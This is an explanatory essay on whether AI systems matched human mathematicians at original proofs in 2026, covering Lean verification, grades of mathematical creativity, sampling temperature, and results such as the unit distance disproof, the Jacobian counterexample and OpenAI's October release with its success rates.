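# Can AI match human mathematicians at original proofs, and what limits the variety of its solutions?

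## What counts as an original proof, and how a language model produces one

A mathematical proof is an argument that shows beyond doubt that a statement is true, starting from what mathematicians already accept. Finding new proofs is a large part of research mathematicians' work, and during 2026 artificial intelligence (AI) systems began to do it in large numbers. On 6 October the AI company OpenAI published 722 machine-written manuscripts. Xie's *What the Machine Invented* (2026) counts 372 families of problems among them. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers, was proved with AI in November.

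Mathematicians disagree about whether such results put machines level with people. The variety of a machine's solutions matters a good deal to this question because of how these systems work. Most of them use a language model, a program that predicts the next piece of a text. The model writes many complete attempts at a proof, and a person or a second program keeps the correct ones. Extra attempts help only to the extent that they differ. If an attempt fails because its main idea cannot work, thousands of rewordings of that idea will fail too, but a few attempts with different ideas might succeed. The main idea of a proof, as distinct from its wording or the order of its steps, is called its solution strategy.

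### Proofs, formal proofs and what a checker guarantees

Philosophers have not settled what makes an argument a proof. Tanswell and Berg, in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, discuss several proposed conditions. One is that a proof should be surveyable, meaning that a rational person can grasp and verify it as a whole. Another is that it should at least be fixable, meaning that experts could easily correct any errors without substantial new mathematics. A third is that it should be transferable, meaning that the steps alone convince an expert who considers each one.

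Some accepted mathematics does not fit neatly with any of these. The classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry, fills thousands of pages that no single person can survey, and the people who worked on it expect small errors in it. The 1977 proof that four colours suffice for any flat map relied on a computer to check 1,482 configurations. Mathematicians accept both, but they do not accept the Miller–Rabin test as a proof that a number is prime, even though it can make this as close to certain as one likes. Its result depends on somebody having run the test properly with suitably chosen numbers, so reliability alone is evidently not enough. For most purposes, a proof is a finite chain of steps, each of which follows from earlier steps or accepted axioms, and each of which a competent reader could check.

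A formal proof can be checked without relying on a reader's judgement. Its author writes every step in a language with exact rules, and software called a proof assistant tests each step against those rules. Writing in this much detail is laborious. In *Mathematical Reasoning and the Computer*, the number theorist Kevin Buzzard (2024) gives the example of expanding (x + y)³ from the axioms of algebra, where just putting the eight resulting terms in order takes many separate applications of the rule that a + b = b + a. Proof assistants therefore come with tactics, small programs that fill in routine steps. Lean is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, according to Taylor (2026) in *Lean for the working mathematician*, and its users share a large library of checked mathematics called Mathlib. Freer and Subramanian (2026) explain in *Lean* that the system has a small trusted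 core, the kernel, which checks proofs from untrusted sources. The design suits AI so well because the kernel applies the same rules whether a person or a program wrote the proof.

Here is a statement in Lean, from the Lean project's home page:

```
theorem exists_infinite_primes (n : ℕ) :
    ∃ p, n ≤ p ∧ Prime p
```

The symbol ℕ stands for the natural numbers, ∃ for "there exists" and ∧ for "and". The statement means that for every natural number n there is a prime p at least as large as n, so there are infinitely many primes. The proof is a modern version of Euclid's. Let p be the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, where n! is the product of the numbers from 1 to n. If p were smaller than n, it would divide n!. Since it also divides n! + 1, it would then have to divide 1, which no prime does.

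When Lean accepts a proof, the statement as written follows from the definitions and axioms in the file and its imports. Whether it is the statement the author had in mind is another matter, and the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* leaves that to human readers. Consider a second example:

```
def FLT : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a Lean blog, uses almost the same lines to distinguish two things that mathematicians call "a theorem". Lean will accept the definition, because stating something is not proving it, but will reject every attempted proof. A mistake in the formal statement can also turn a hard conjecture into something easy to prove. The Lean community's *Did you prove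 it?* warns that anybody can attach the label TheRiemannHypothesis to a statement that is not the Riemann hypothesis.

Such mismatches occur in AI mathematics. Of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One of those papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary from the paper. Some statements are also very long. The company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blog's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the exceptional groups.

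The kernel itself can be wrong. In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed a bug that let a malicious program get the kernel to accept a proof of any statement, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026). The usual defence is to compare the theorem automatically with a trusted copy of the statement and then run several independently written checkers. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes such an examination of the 17-million-line November proof. An error is very unlikely with these checks, which included two checkers formally proved unable to accept a false proof.

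Tanswell and Berg nevertheless hold that a language model's proof can never give proper mathematical justification, even if it is formally checked. They worry that nobody can be sure a model has the same concepts as human mathematicians. This objection has some force for proofs in ordinary prose but much less for formal proofs, because the proof checker's kernel does not depend on what the model meant by a word, and people have to interpret only the statement and its definitions. The objection still applies to understanding, since a correct proof of 17 million lines may not help its readers see why the theorem holds.

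### Grades of originality

A proof can be correct and old. One might hope to detect novelty by machine as well, for instance by counting a theorem as new if Mathlib does not contain it, but *Beyond Correctness* (2026) points out that this fails in both directions. Plenty of trivial statements are missing from Mathlib because nobody bothered to add them, and plenty of published theorems are missing because nobody has formalized them yet. In any case "original" covers achievements of very different kinds:

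1. A new proof of a known theorem. In 1996 William McCune used an automated prover to settle a conjecture from the 1930s about the axioms of Boolean algebra, the algebra of logic. Within a year Bernd Dahn had a simpler, seven-page proof.
2. A first proof by known methods. The statement was open, but the tools for it already existed. One OpenAI manuscript applies a 2009 theorem about computer circuits to Chowla's conjecture, a problem in number theory.
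3. A new method, which other people can then use elsewhere. Xie took a lemma from one OpenAI manuscript, which had used it for circuits three layers deep, and obtained a result for circuits of every fixed depth.
4. A new concept or theory, which changes what mathematicians study. Perfectoid spaces, which Peter Scholze introduced in the early 2010s and which now run through much of number theory, are a recent case.
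5. A new question. Around 1960 Peter Swinnerton-Dyer had a Cambridge computer count solutions of certain equations overnight. Bryan Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer saw a pattern in the counts and turned it into a conjecture that has occupied number theorists ever since.

This is not a ranking by difficulty. Legendre guessed the rough form of the prime number theorem from tables in the late 1700s, but proving it took another hundred years and some of the best analysis of the nineteenth century.

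Actual proofs are hard to sort into these grades. Xie examined 38 of OpenAI's 372 problem families, chosen for the prominence of the problem. For each family, an AI picked out up to three devices in the argument, searched the literature for precedents, and graded each device as new, a new combination, incremental or unclear. Many verdicts fall between grades. For example, the AI graded the proof that π has irrationality exponent 2 (roughly, that fractions approximate π no better than they approximate a typical number) as "combination bordering new". "New" here means only that the search found no precedent. One may still exist, and Xie lists rediscovery without citation among the recurring patterns. Several devices were graded "new", but the survey found no new foundational theory on the scale of perfectoid spaces.

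In *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), the philosopher Margaret Boden sorted originality differently, into three kinds of creativity based on how an idea relates to earlier thinking. The mathematician Marcus du Sautoy gives a mathematical example of each in the chapter "Three Types of Creativity" of *The Creativity Code*.

Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Du Sautoy's example is Grigori Perelman's use of the mathematics of flow to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a statement about which three-dimensional shapes are really spheres. Exploratory creativity investigates what is possible within an accepted style of thought, a "conceptual space" with its own rules. Mathematicians did this when they classified the finite simple groups, starting from the four axioms that define a group and spending 150 years finding everything the axioms allow. Transformational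 creativity alters or drops one of the rules, which makes new ideas possible. Sixteenth-century mathematicians did this when they admitted a square root of minus one, although every square they knew was positive or zero. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) gives the example of non-Euclidean geometry, which drops Euclid's axiom about parallel lines.

The boundaries between these kinds are not sharp. Some critics hold that transformation is just exploration at a higher level, a search among possible rules. Boden replies that exploration leaves all the initial rules unchanged and transformation does not. But she concedes that there is no clear-cut line, since any rule change, however trivial, allows something that was impossible before, so someone has to judge whether the change was fundamental. A great theorem also usually belongs to more than one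 kind. Richard Hamilton had introduced the flow that Perelman used and had proposed it for this problem, so the combination was Hamilton's. Perelman's contribution was largely the new techniques that made it work.

Boden thought combinational creativity was the hardest kind for computers. Any program can put two ideas side by side, but to discard the dull pairs it needs a vast and subtly organised store of knowledge, which no program had in 2009. Language models, trained on much of written mathematics, now have something like that store. One of the patterns Xie found repeatedly in OpenAI's proofs was the use of established methods in new settings, which is combinational creativity almost by definition.

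### Producing a proof and reproducing one

Boden's essay for the National Humanities Center, *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), also distinguishes P-creative ("psychological") ideas from H-creative ("historical") ones. An idea is P-creative if it is new to the person who has it, even if others had it earlier. It is H-creative if, as far as anyone knows, nobody has had it before. Euclid's argument is P-creative for a student who works it out without having seen it, and it was also H-creative for Euclid, or whoever found it first.

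This gives two tests for a machine. The first is whether it can prove an open problem. If the problem really is open, the machine can't have copied the proof, and the organisers of the First Proof project tried to ensure this by using unpublished research problems from eleven mathematicians. The second is whether it could reproduce a landmark result, one that changed what mathematicians could do afterwards, from the knowledge available at the time. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) suggests a knowledge-cutoff test, which involves training a language model only on mathematics up to some date and comparing its discoveries with what people later found. In the extreme version, a system called "MathZero" would start from the foundations alone and have to rediscover everything.

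Passing one of these tests does not imply passing the other. A system with all of today's mathematics might settle an open problem using concepts that people took two centuries to invent, yet be unable to invent them itself. Rebuilding calculus from the texts of 1650 would be astonishing, but it would add nothing to mathematics. The tests also have different weaknesses. Everybody agrees that a historic result mattered, but today's models have been trained on the answer, and even the wording of the question can give part of it away. Nobody has the answer to a new problem in advance, but it may take decades to find out whether the result matters. Du Sautoy's own challenge is historical. He asks whether a computer would ever come up with the square root of minus one if mathematicians had gone on insisting that no number has a negative square and it had only their writings to learn from.

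### How a language model writes a proof

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token that might come next. If z_i is the score of token i, the model assigns that token the probability

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

where the sum runs over all possible tokens and T is the temperature, a positive number that the user or developer sets. The program then draws one token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. A complete solution drawn in this way is one attempt, or sample.

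Suppose a proof begins "We argue by", and only three tokens can follow, with scores 2, 1 and 0.

| Next token | Score | Probability at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| contradiction | 2 | 0.867 | 0.506 |
| induction | 1 | 0.117 | 0.307 |
| counting | 0 | 0.016 | 0.186 |

At T = 2 the three exponentials are e¹ = 2.718, e^0.5 = 1.649 and e⁰ = 1, which add up to 5.367, so "contradiction" has probability 2.718/5.367 = 0.506. About two in a hundred attempts would begin with counting at the lower temperature, compared with about nineteen at T = 2. As T approaches 0 the model becomes almost certain to choose the top-scoring token, and as T grows the three probabilities become nearly equal. Tanswell and Berg note that a model will not usually give the same output twice for the same input unless the temperature is 0.

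Temperature looks more effective in this example than it would in a real proof, because here a single word picks the strategy. In a real proof, most tokens settle only wording and notation, and the main idea develops over many tokens. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the probability of a strategy is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that express it. A model can therefore write a thousand different texts that share one strategy. Raising the temperature makes unusual ideas more likely, but it also makes rewordings and mistakes more likely. If a model made a fatal mistake once every thousand tokens on average, and could not go back to correct it, fewer than one in a hundred 5,000-token proofs would be free of fatal mistakes.

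The scores come from training. First, a program adjusts the model's internal numbers, using an enormous body of text, to give a higher probability to the token that came next in the text. This produces a base model, which continues a text the way similar texts tend to continue. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and on people's judgements of its answers, so that it responds to a question instead of continuing it. This later training can cause mode collapse, in which a model repeatedly gives nearly the same answer although other good answers exist.

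A model can get some way in mathematics by imitating known proofs. Buzzard describes how ChatGPT in 2023 could recite Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. When asked to prove that infinitely many primes end in 7, it adapted the same argument and confidently assumed that a certain number ending in 7 must have a prime factor ending in 7. This assumption is unjustified because some numbers ending in 7 have no such factor. For example, 57 is 3 × 19, and neither prime ends in 7.

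Reinforcement learning penalizes wrong answers, which imitation does not. It searches for whatever earns a high reward. In 2021 Adam Wagner used it to test a conjecture that a certain sum of two quantities is at least 1 + √(n − 1) for any connected network of n points. His program repeatedly altered a network of 19 points to make the sum smaller until it fell below the bound, about 5.24. That made the network a counterexample, an object that shows a general statement to be false. Language models usually use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model generates attempts, an automatic check such as Lean accepts or rejects them, and training makes the accepted ones more probable. Buzzard saw an obstacle in the scoring, because a proof gets either 0% or 100% and a half-finished one has no natural score. The model therefore learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt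 fails. This is why the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, which researchers call pass@k, matters during training as well as afterwards.

### What mathematicians expected in 2024

Buzzard had spent years promoting Lean, but was cautious about AI in a survey published in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* in early 2024. AI systems, Buzzard reported, wrote formal proofs at the level of a strong schoolchild or an average first-year undergraduate. A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the world contest for school pupils, was "surely still at least a few years away". Some people thought machines might one day prove interesting deep conjectures by themselves, but Buzzard saw no evidence of it yet and called the idea science fiction. The results of 2026 have made that judgement out of date. Introducing Taylor's account of how mathematicians now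 check their papers in Lean with AI, Buzzard suspected that such a description of 2026 would have seemed unbelievable in 2024.

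## The view that AI already matches human mathematicians at proving theorems

Less than three years after Buzzard's survey, a number of mathematicians think machines have caught up with people at proving theorems. They base this on machines' performance on open problems, which have no known proof to remember. These problems are also hard, and specialists have often spent years on them.

The number theorist Arul Shankar took this view as early as May 2026, writing in a comment that OpenAI (2026) published with its first major result that current models are "capable of having original ingenious ideas" and of carrying them out. By October some mathematicians were making stronger claims. Häggström (2026), in *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event*, called OpenAI's October release arguably the greatest upheaval in the history of mathematics. The release solved several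 problems about percolation (how connected clusters form in random networks) that Häggström, a probabilist, had worked on without success in the 1990s and early 2000s. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that everybody in mathematics and theoretical computer science who cared about solving crisply stated problems was now in the same position.

On this view, an AI system given a precise statement is now about as likely to settle it as a good specialist is. The view doesn't require machines to pose good questions or build theories. Besides the Riemann hypothesis, the evidence comes mostly from six announcements between May and October 2026.

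### Unit distances and cycle covers

The first concerned a question that Paul Erdős asked in 1946. If n points lie in a plane, how many pairs of them can be exactly one unit apart? Points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Shrinking the grid so that a longer distance becomes the unit can give more pairs. For example, 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², and each sum gives a point well inside the grid eight others at distance √65. If √65 becomes the unit, such a point has sixteen partners instead of four, and the number of pairs rises to about 8n. Numbers that are sums of two squares in more ways give even more pairs. Erdős used them to get n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The term C/log log n shrinks towards 0 as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

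On 20 May OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved this. For infinitely many values of n, there are arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The model gave no value for δ, but the Princeton mathematician Will Sawin soon showed that 0.014 works. Though small, a fixed term in the exponent eventually exceeds one that shrinks to zero as n grows. The true maximum still lies between this and an upper bound of about n^(4/3) from 1984.

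The grid arrangement can also be described using the Gaussian integers, which are the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Writing 65 as a sum of two squares amounts to factoring it in the Gaussian integers: 65 = (8 + i)(8 − i) = (7 + 4i)(7 − 4i). The model replaced the Gaussian integers with more complicated number systems that have more symmetry and so produce many more differences of length one. It then showed that suitable systems exist using class field towers and Golod–Shafarevich theory, tools that specialists in algebraic number theory already knew well.

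According to OpenAI, the proof came from a general-purpose model that it was testing on a collection of Erdős problems. OpenAI had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or built it to search through proof strategies. A group of outside mathematicians checked the argument and wrote a companion paper, in which the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers called the result a milestone. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) calls the proof the first historically significant one to come from an AI model, and reports that related techniques settled other important problems within days. One later paper, by Thomas Bloom, Sawin and two co-authors, disproves the sum-product conjecture for real numbers. Such follow-up work supports the strong view, because experts do not usually build on a result they consider only a curiosity.

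The next result came with its prompt. On 10 July OpenAI published a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, timed to the full public release of its model GPT-5.6 Sol. The conjecture, which several mathematicians made in the 1970s, is about networks of dots joined by lines. It says that one can choose loops in the network so that every line belongs to exactly two of them. For the edges of a cube the six square faces do the job, since each edge borders two faces. The conjecture leaves out networks in which a single line is the only link between two parts, because no loop can use such a line. Howlett (2026), in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, adds that the proof never needs more than eight cycles. (That is eight in the graph theorist's broad sense, where several loops can count together as one cycle. Large networks have too many lines for eight single loops to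 cover.)

The prompt told the model to split the work among up to 64 parallel agents, which are copies of the model that work independently and exchange messages. It also told the model not to dismiss the problem just because nobody had solved it, and to spend at least eight hours on it before considering giving up. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Howlett that most of the text was meant to get the model to put in the necessary effort. The people involved therefore contributed instructions to persist and a way of organising the work, but no visible mathematics. The Princeton combinatorialist Noga Alon was surprised at how short the proof was.

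### The Jacobian counterexample

Later in July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced in a casual post on X that the Jacobian conjecture is false. Alpöge had found a counterexample with Anthropic's model Fable 5, and it was short enough to include in full in the post.

It concerns polynomial maps, which take in some numbers and return equally many, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Here is one with two inputs x and y and two outputs u and v:

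u = x + (x + y)²
v = y − (x + y)²

It sends the point (1, 1) to (5, −3). To go backwards, add the outputs. The squares cancel, so u + v = x + y, and this gives

x = u − (u + v)²
y = v + (u + v)²

Putting in (5, −3) returns (1, 1), as it should. The map is reversible, and its inverse is again a polynomial map.

The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or squeezes the plane close to a given point. For two variables it is

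(∂u/∂x)(∂v/∂y) − (∂u/∂y)(∂v/∂x)

where ∂u/∂x is the rate at which u changes as x changes and y stays put. In the example, with s standing for x + y, it comes to

(1 + 2s)(1 − 2s) − (2s)(−2s) = 1 − 4s² + 4s² = 1

The variables have cancelled. This map bends shapes, but it keeps every small area the same size, wherever in the plane that area lies.

Every polynomial map with a polynomial inverse also has a constant determinant. Doing the map and then undoing it changes nothing, so the determinants of the map and its inverse multiply to 1, and two polynomials can only multiply to 1 if both are constants. The Jacobian conjecture is the converse, that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse if its determinant is a constant other than 0. The map u = x², v = y shows why people believed this. It has no inverse, since (1, 0) and (−1, 0) both go to (1, 0), and its determinant is not constant. The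 determinant is 2x, which is 0 along the line where the map folds the plane. Maps built with exponentials and sines can have determinant 1 everywhere and still send several points to one place, which the conjecture rules out for polynomial maps.

Ludwig Kraus stated the two-dimensional case of the Jacobian conjecture in 1884, and Ott-Heinrich Keller stated the general one in 1939. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* recounts that several well-known mathematicians published proofs containing subtle errors. Alpöge's map has three inputs and three outputs. Its determinant is −2 everywhere, so it doubles every small volume and, because of the minus sign, also mirrors it. The map sends more than one point to the same place, so it has no inverse, and the conjecture is false in three dimensions. It is also false in every higher dimension, because adding variables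 that the map leaves unchanged does not alter the determinant or separate the points that coincide. The two-dimensional case remains open, though computations have confirmed it for polynomials up to degree 100.

Anybody can check such a counterexample by working out nine rates of change, combining them into the determinant, seeing that the variables cancel, and then substituting two of the colliding points into the map. Finding one is harder because there are so many possible maps. A polynomial in three variables of degree at most 7 can have 120 coefficients, so a map made of three such polynomials can have 360. Even if every coefficient had to be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10^172 maps to try. According to Monash Lens, the difficulty is finding a good way through this space.

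The counterexample is beyond dispute, but it is weaker evidence of what AI can do than the unit distance proof. Alpöge is a professional mathematician, and when the result came out, nobody outside Anthropic knew what prompts Alpöge had given Fable 5 or what it had produced in response. The model might have found the map by itself, or it might have carried out a search that Alpöge had largely designed.

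### Ten results in August and a Millennium problem in September

On 1 August OpenAI published ten results from very different parts of mathematics, produced by an internal version of its next major model, Astra. One shows that non-sofic groups exist, which was previously unknown. These are groups that finite permutations cannot approximate in a certain sense. Another settles a conjecture of Ehrhart by finding, in every dimension, the largest possible volume of a convex body whose centre of mass is the only grid point inside it. In the plane this is 4.5, attained by the triangle with corners (−1, −1), (2, −1) and (−1, 2). A third answers a question of Erdős about colouring the lines between every pair of points in a set so that no triangle has a single colour. With two colours this is possible for five points but not for six. The new result shows that the largest possible number of points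 grows faster than exponentially with the number of colours.

According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model generated the mathematical arguments, people used the same model to write them up, and the model then produced a Lean proof of each. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that the manuscripts total 249 pages and that the Lean files contain no "sorry", the word used in Lean to mark a step as still unproved.

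The cost was low, although people have read the figure in two ways. The programmer Willison (2026) wrote that OpenAI had spent less than $2,000 on each problem. OpenAI's page lists a total of roughly $2,000 for the tokens needed to find the solutions to "these problems", at its prices for GPT-5.6 Sol. That total covers all ten problems, so each cost about $200. It excludes the write-ups, the Lean proofs and whatever OpenAI spent on problems that the model failed to solve.

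The September result was far more expensive. On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, allow a smoothly flowing fluid in three dimensions to "blow up", reaching infinite speed at some point after a finite time. Whether this can happen is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that 10,000 agents worked on the proof under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, using a model not available to the public. OpenAI, quoted by Willison, says that the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens on this problem, and that writing and checking the Lean proof took another 17 hours. Including the other problems they attempted, the agents produced about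 300 billion tokens. Willison prices that total at $15 million by the public rates for GPT-6 Astra, which would make the share for Navier–Stokes about $6.5 million.

A dispute over credit began at once. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working with Alpöge on a closely related problem. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up Navier–Stokes after learning that he and Alpöge were using a specific method on the related problem, which OpenAI denied. In a statement quoted by Willison, OpenAI says it began work on 1 September after hearing a rumour that it later realised was about Alpöge and Buckmaster. It says it finished on 6 September and then contacted them, believing that they had a solution too. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the wider question of whether researchers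 can safely use an AI company's tools on unpublished work. Alpöge and Buckmaster followed with a stronger result in November.

The dispute over credit does not affect whether Lean accepts the proof, but it does affect how much the proof shows about machine ability. If OpenAI's version is right, it heard only that somebody was close. Even that would tell a company that the problem was within reach and worth spending several million dollars on, which no one working on Navier–Stokes in 2025 could have been sure of. If Buckmaster is right, the agents also started with part of the strategy. On either account, the agents did an enormous amount of difficult mathematics in five days, but they did not choose when to attempt the problem, and it is unclear how much of the direction was theirs.

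### The October release

OpenAI's release of 6 October answers several of these doubts, because most of its results came from one simple procedure. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that OpenAI says it gave a single prompt to a single agent for most of them. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) says "almost all". OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives the average effort per result as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which any subscriber can buy. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result, and note that this average effort rules out swarms of 10,000 agents. With so little human involvement in each result, it is implausible that an expert steered the model to hundreds of different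 proofs.

The release has 722 manuscripts but only 372 problems, because many problems took several papers. One example is Hilbert's tenth problem for the rational numbers, which is whether any procedure can tell, for every polynomial equation, if it has a solution in fractions. The model's answer is that none can. Its 62-page proof relies on two other new results, each with its own paper in the release. If a result fails, the proofs that rely on it fail too. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that on 7 October the company withdrew one paper because of a sign error and two others that depended on its construction, leaving 719 manuscripts.

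Some of the problems are among the best known in their fields. One paper shows that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously excluded zeros only from a thin region that narrows as the imaginary part grows. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari as saying that nobody had imagined such a result without a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI says that this paper did not come from the standard method, and it probably took much more than three hours. Another paper proves the Unique Games Conjecture. It implies that, for a large family of optimisation problems, getting even slightly closer to the best answer than one standard algorithm does is as hard as solving the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check.

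In 2007 Greg Kuperberg and Aaronson asked whether a quantum computer could carry out every possible quantum operation efficiently if it had access to a suitable table of yes-or-no answers. The model proved that it could, which Aaronson writes is the opposite of what most people in the field expected. The unit distance proof also went against the prevailing opinion. Results like these are better evidence for the strong view than proofs of what everyone already believed, because a system that only repeated what mathematicians have written would tend to reach the conclusions they expected.

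The papers' correctness was only partly verified. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues found complete Lean proofs for 42% of the release. By then, 14 papers had needed repairs, in addition to the three that were withdrawn. OpenAI had promised more Lean code, and in November the Xena blog put the share of papers with code at about 45%. The Xena post also found that some of this code proves less than the paper's main theorem. For the rest, readers had to rely on experts working through the text, which was slow. The day after the release, Aaronson thought that humans had so far understood almost none of the proofs. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had spent years trying to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, found the paper on it so badly written that nobody could read it without an AI's help. Moshkovitz also reported that it contained a completely new and bizarre code and that its citations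 were often irrelevant.

### How often the models fail

Until October companies had announced their successes and said little about their failures. They had also given people reason to be careful about the successes. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* recalls that in October 2025 OpenAI staff celebrated breakthroughs by GPT-5 on Erdős problems, and that an executive deleted a post about them after a backlash. The model had found solutions that were already in the literature. When the ten results came out in August, Willison remarked that there was no news on how many problems OpenAI had spent money on without solving them. A month later the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumour that the company had tried about 500 problems to get its ten, a success rate of 2%. The rumour is second-hand, but no better figure was available until OpenAI published its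 own numbers.

Selective reporting is less misleading here than in a drug trial. If a company runs fifty small trials of a useless drug and publishes the best two, chance alone can make the drug look good. Chance does not produce a correct proof of a hard theorem, so even one proof that a model found without help shows that it can find one, however many failures the company leaves unpublished. The failures do matter when comparing the model with people, because a specialist who solves one problem in ten and a model that solves one in a thousand can both produce an impressive list if the model is given enough problems.

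The October release came with a denominator. OpenAI said that the model had attempted about 4,000 research problems, a figure that The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) and other outlets reported. Leech and colleagues give OpenAI's breakdown of the 372 by how complete the solutions are, which leads to these approximate rates:

| Outcome | Problems | Share of about 4,000 |
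|---|---|---|
| Full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| Special cases only | about 100 | 2.5% |
| Other progress | about 37 | 0.9% |
| Any of these | 372 | 9.3% |

So the 9% figure covers both solutions and partial progress, and the rate for complete solutions is nearer 6%. Either rate is remarkable, at a few hundred dollars per success, for problems that people had tried and failed to solve. The true rates may be a little higher, because TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) describes the 372 as groups into which OpenAI organised its results, and some groups may cover more than one of the 4,000 problems.

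A success rate also depends on how the problems were chosen. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had given a rate of 45% in an earlier announcement, presumably for a different set of problems. Choosing obscure questions that nobody had seriously tried could raise the rate, and choosing the most famous ones could lower it. Much of the early evidence came from the Erdős problems. Erdős posed thousands of questions, most of them short and easy to state. Some attracted generations of specialists and others hardly anyone. A company that runs its model on such a collection will find whichever problems happen to be easy, and Erdős's name makes each of them sound important. Sutherland suspects that even famous problems can have easy solutions that go unnoticed for decades, because experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard.

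The October results do not fit this explanation well. They include 90 of the 500 problems on a list of the most important open problems in mathematics. That is 18%, about twice the overall success rate, though the list's exact order deserves little weight because AI systems compiled it. If the model were mainly solving neglected curiosities, it should have done worse on the famous problems. Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples, so most are general proofs and not objects that a lucky search might have found.

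The figures leave out several things needed for a fair comparison. The count of 4,000 attempts does not show how often the model produced a convincing but false proof that someone at OpenAI, or another program, then threw away. This matters because a mathematician who announces ten proofs, nine of them wrong, is much less useful than one who announces a single correct proof and admits defeat on the rest. The 17 withdrawals and repairs show only that few errors had been found in the published papers in the first days. OpenAI's average of three hours per result also excludes failed attempts. If a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one, the 4,000 attempts cost between $400,000 and $4 million at the rough prices above, or about $1,100 to $11,000 for each of the 372 successes, which is still cheap compared with a researcher's salary.

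Outsiders also cannot repeat the experiment. OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the results, and in October the model was not available. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, the cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) complained that nobody outside knew how the system was designed or trained, or whether it used Lean while searching for proofs. Marcus argued that the first report left unclear whether the system was a step towards general intelligence or a clever use of Lean and machine-made training data in a field where a program can check the answers. This is a serious gap for a claim about general intelligence, but it matters less for the claim about proving theorems, since a system that proves them by a clever use of Lean still proves them. Marcus also wrote that nothing was known about the failure rate, though the count of 4,000 is at least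 a partial answer.

An outside body can do better by fixing the list of problems in advance, so that failures count even if the developer would not have mentioned them. The research organisation Epoch AI has done this with 68 Erdős problems, none of which had a known solution in August 2026. It tests each new model without internet access but with an offline collection of mathematics papers and tools such as a computer algebra system, and it uses Lean to check the answers. The list will become less useful as solutions are published and enter the training data of later models. On a separate list of open problems, Epoch AI has had to add the label "human + AI" for cases in which people directed a model through many rounds and the problem would probably have stayed open without the model. Some cases are still hard to classify. In August, Epoch marked the construction of a Hadamard matrix of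 order 668 (a square table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places) as solved by AI, although the announcement credited three people along with Anthropic's model Claude.

The 9% solve rate is hard to read as a score against human mathematicians, because nobody has measured the human rate. No group of specialists has ever worked through 4,000 open problems from every part of mathematics, at three hours each or at any other pace. People's past record on the list is no substitute, because a problem stays there only as long as people have failed to solve it. Any capable newcomer with different strengths will solve some of the problems they missed, even if it would do worse on the ones they solved. No individual could have produced the October release, since no individual knows enough of the fields in it. But a count of solved problems doesn't show whether the model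 would beat a good number theorist on a new problem in number theory if each had a month.

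## The view that AI succeeds by trying known techniques many times

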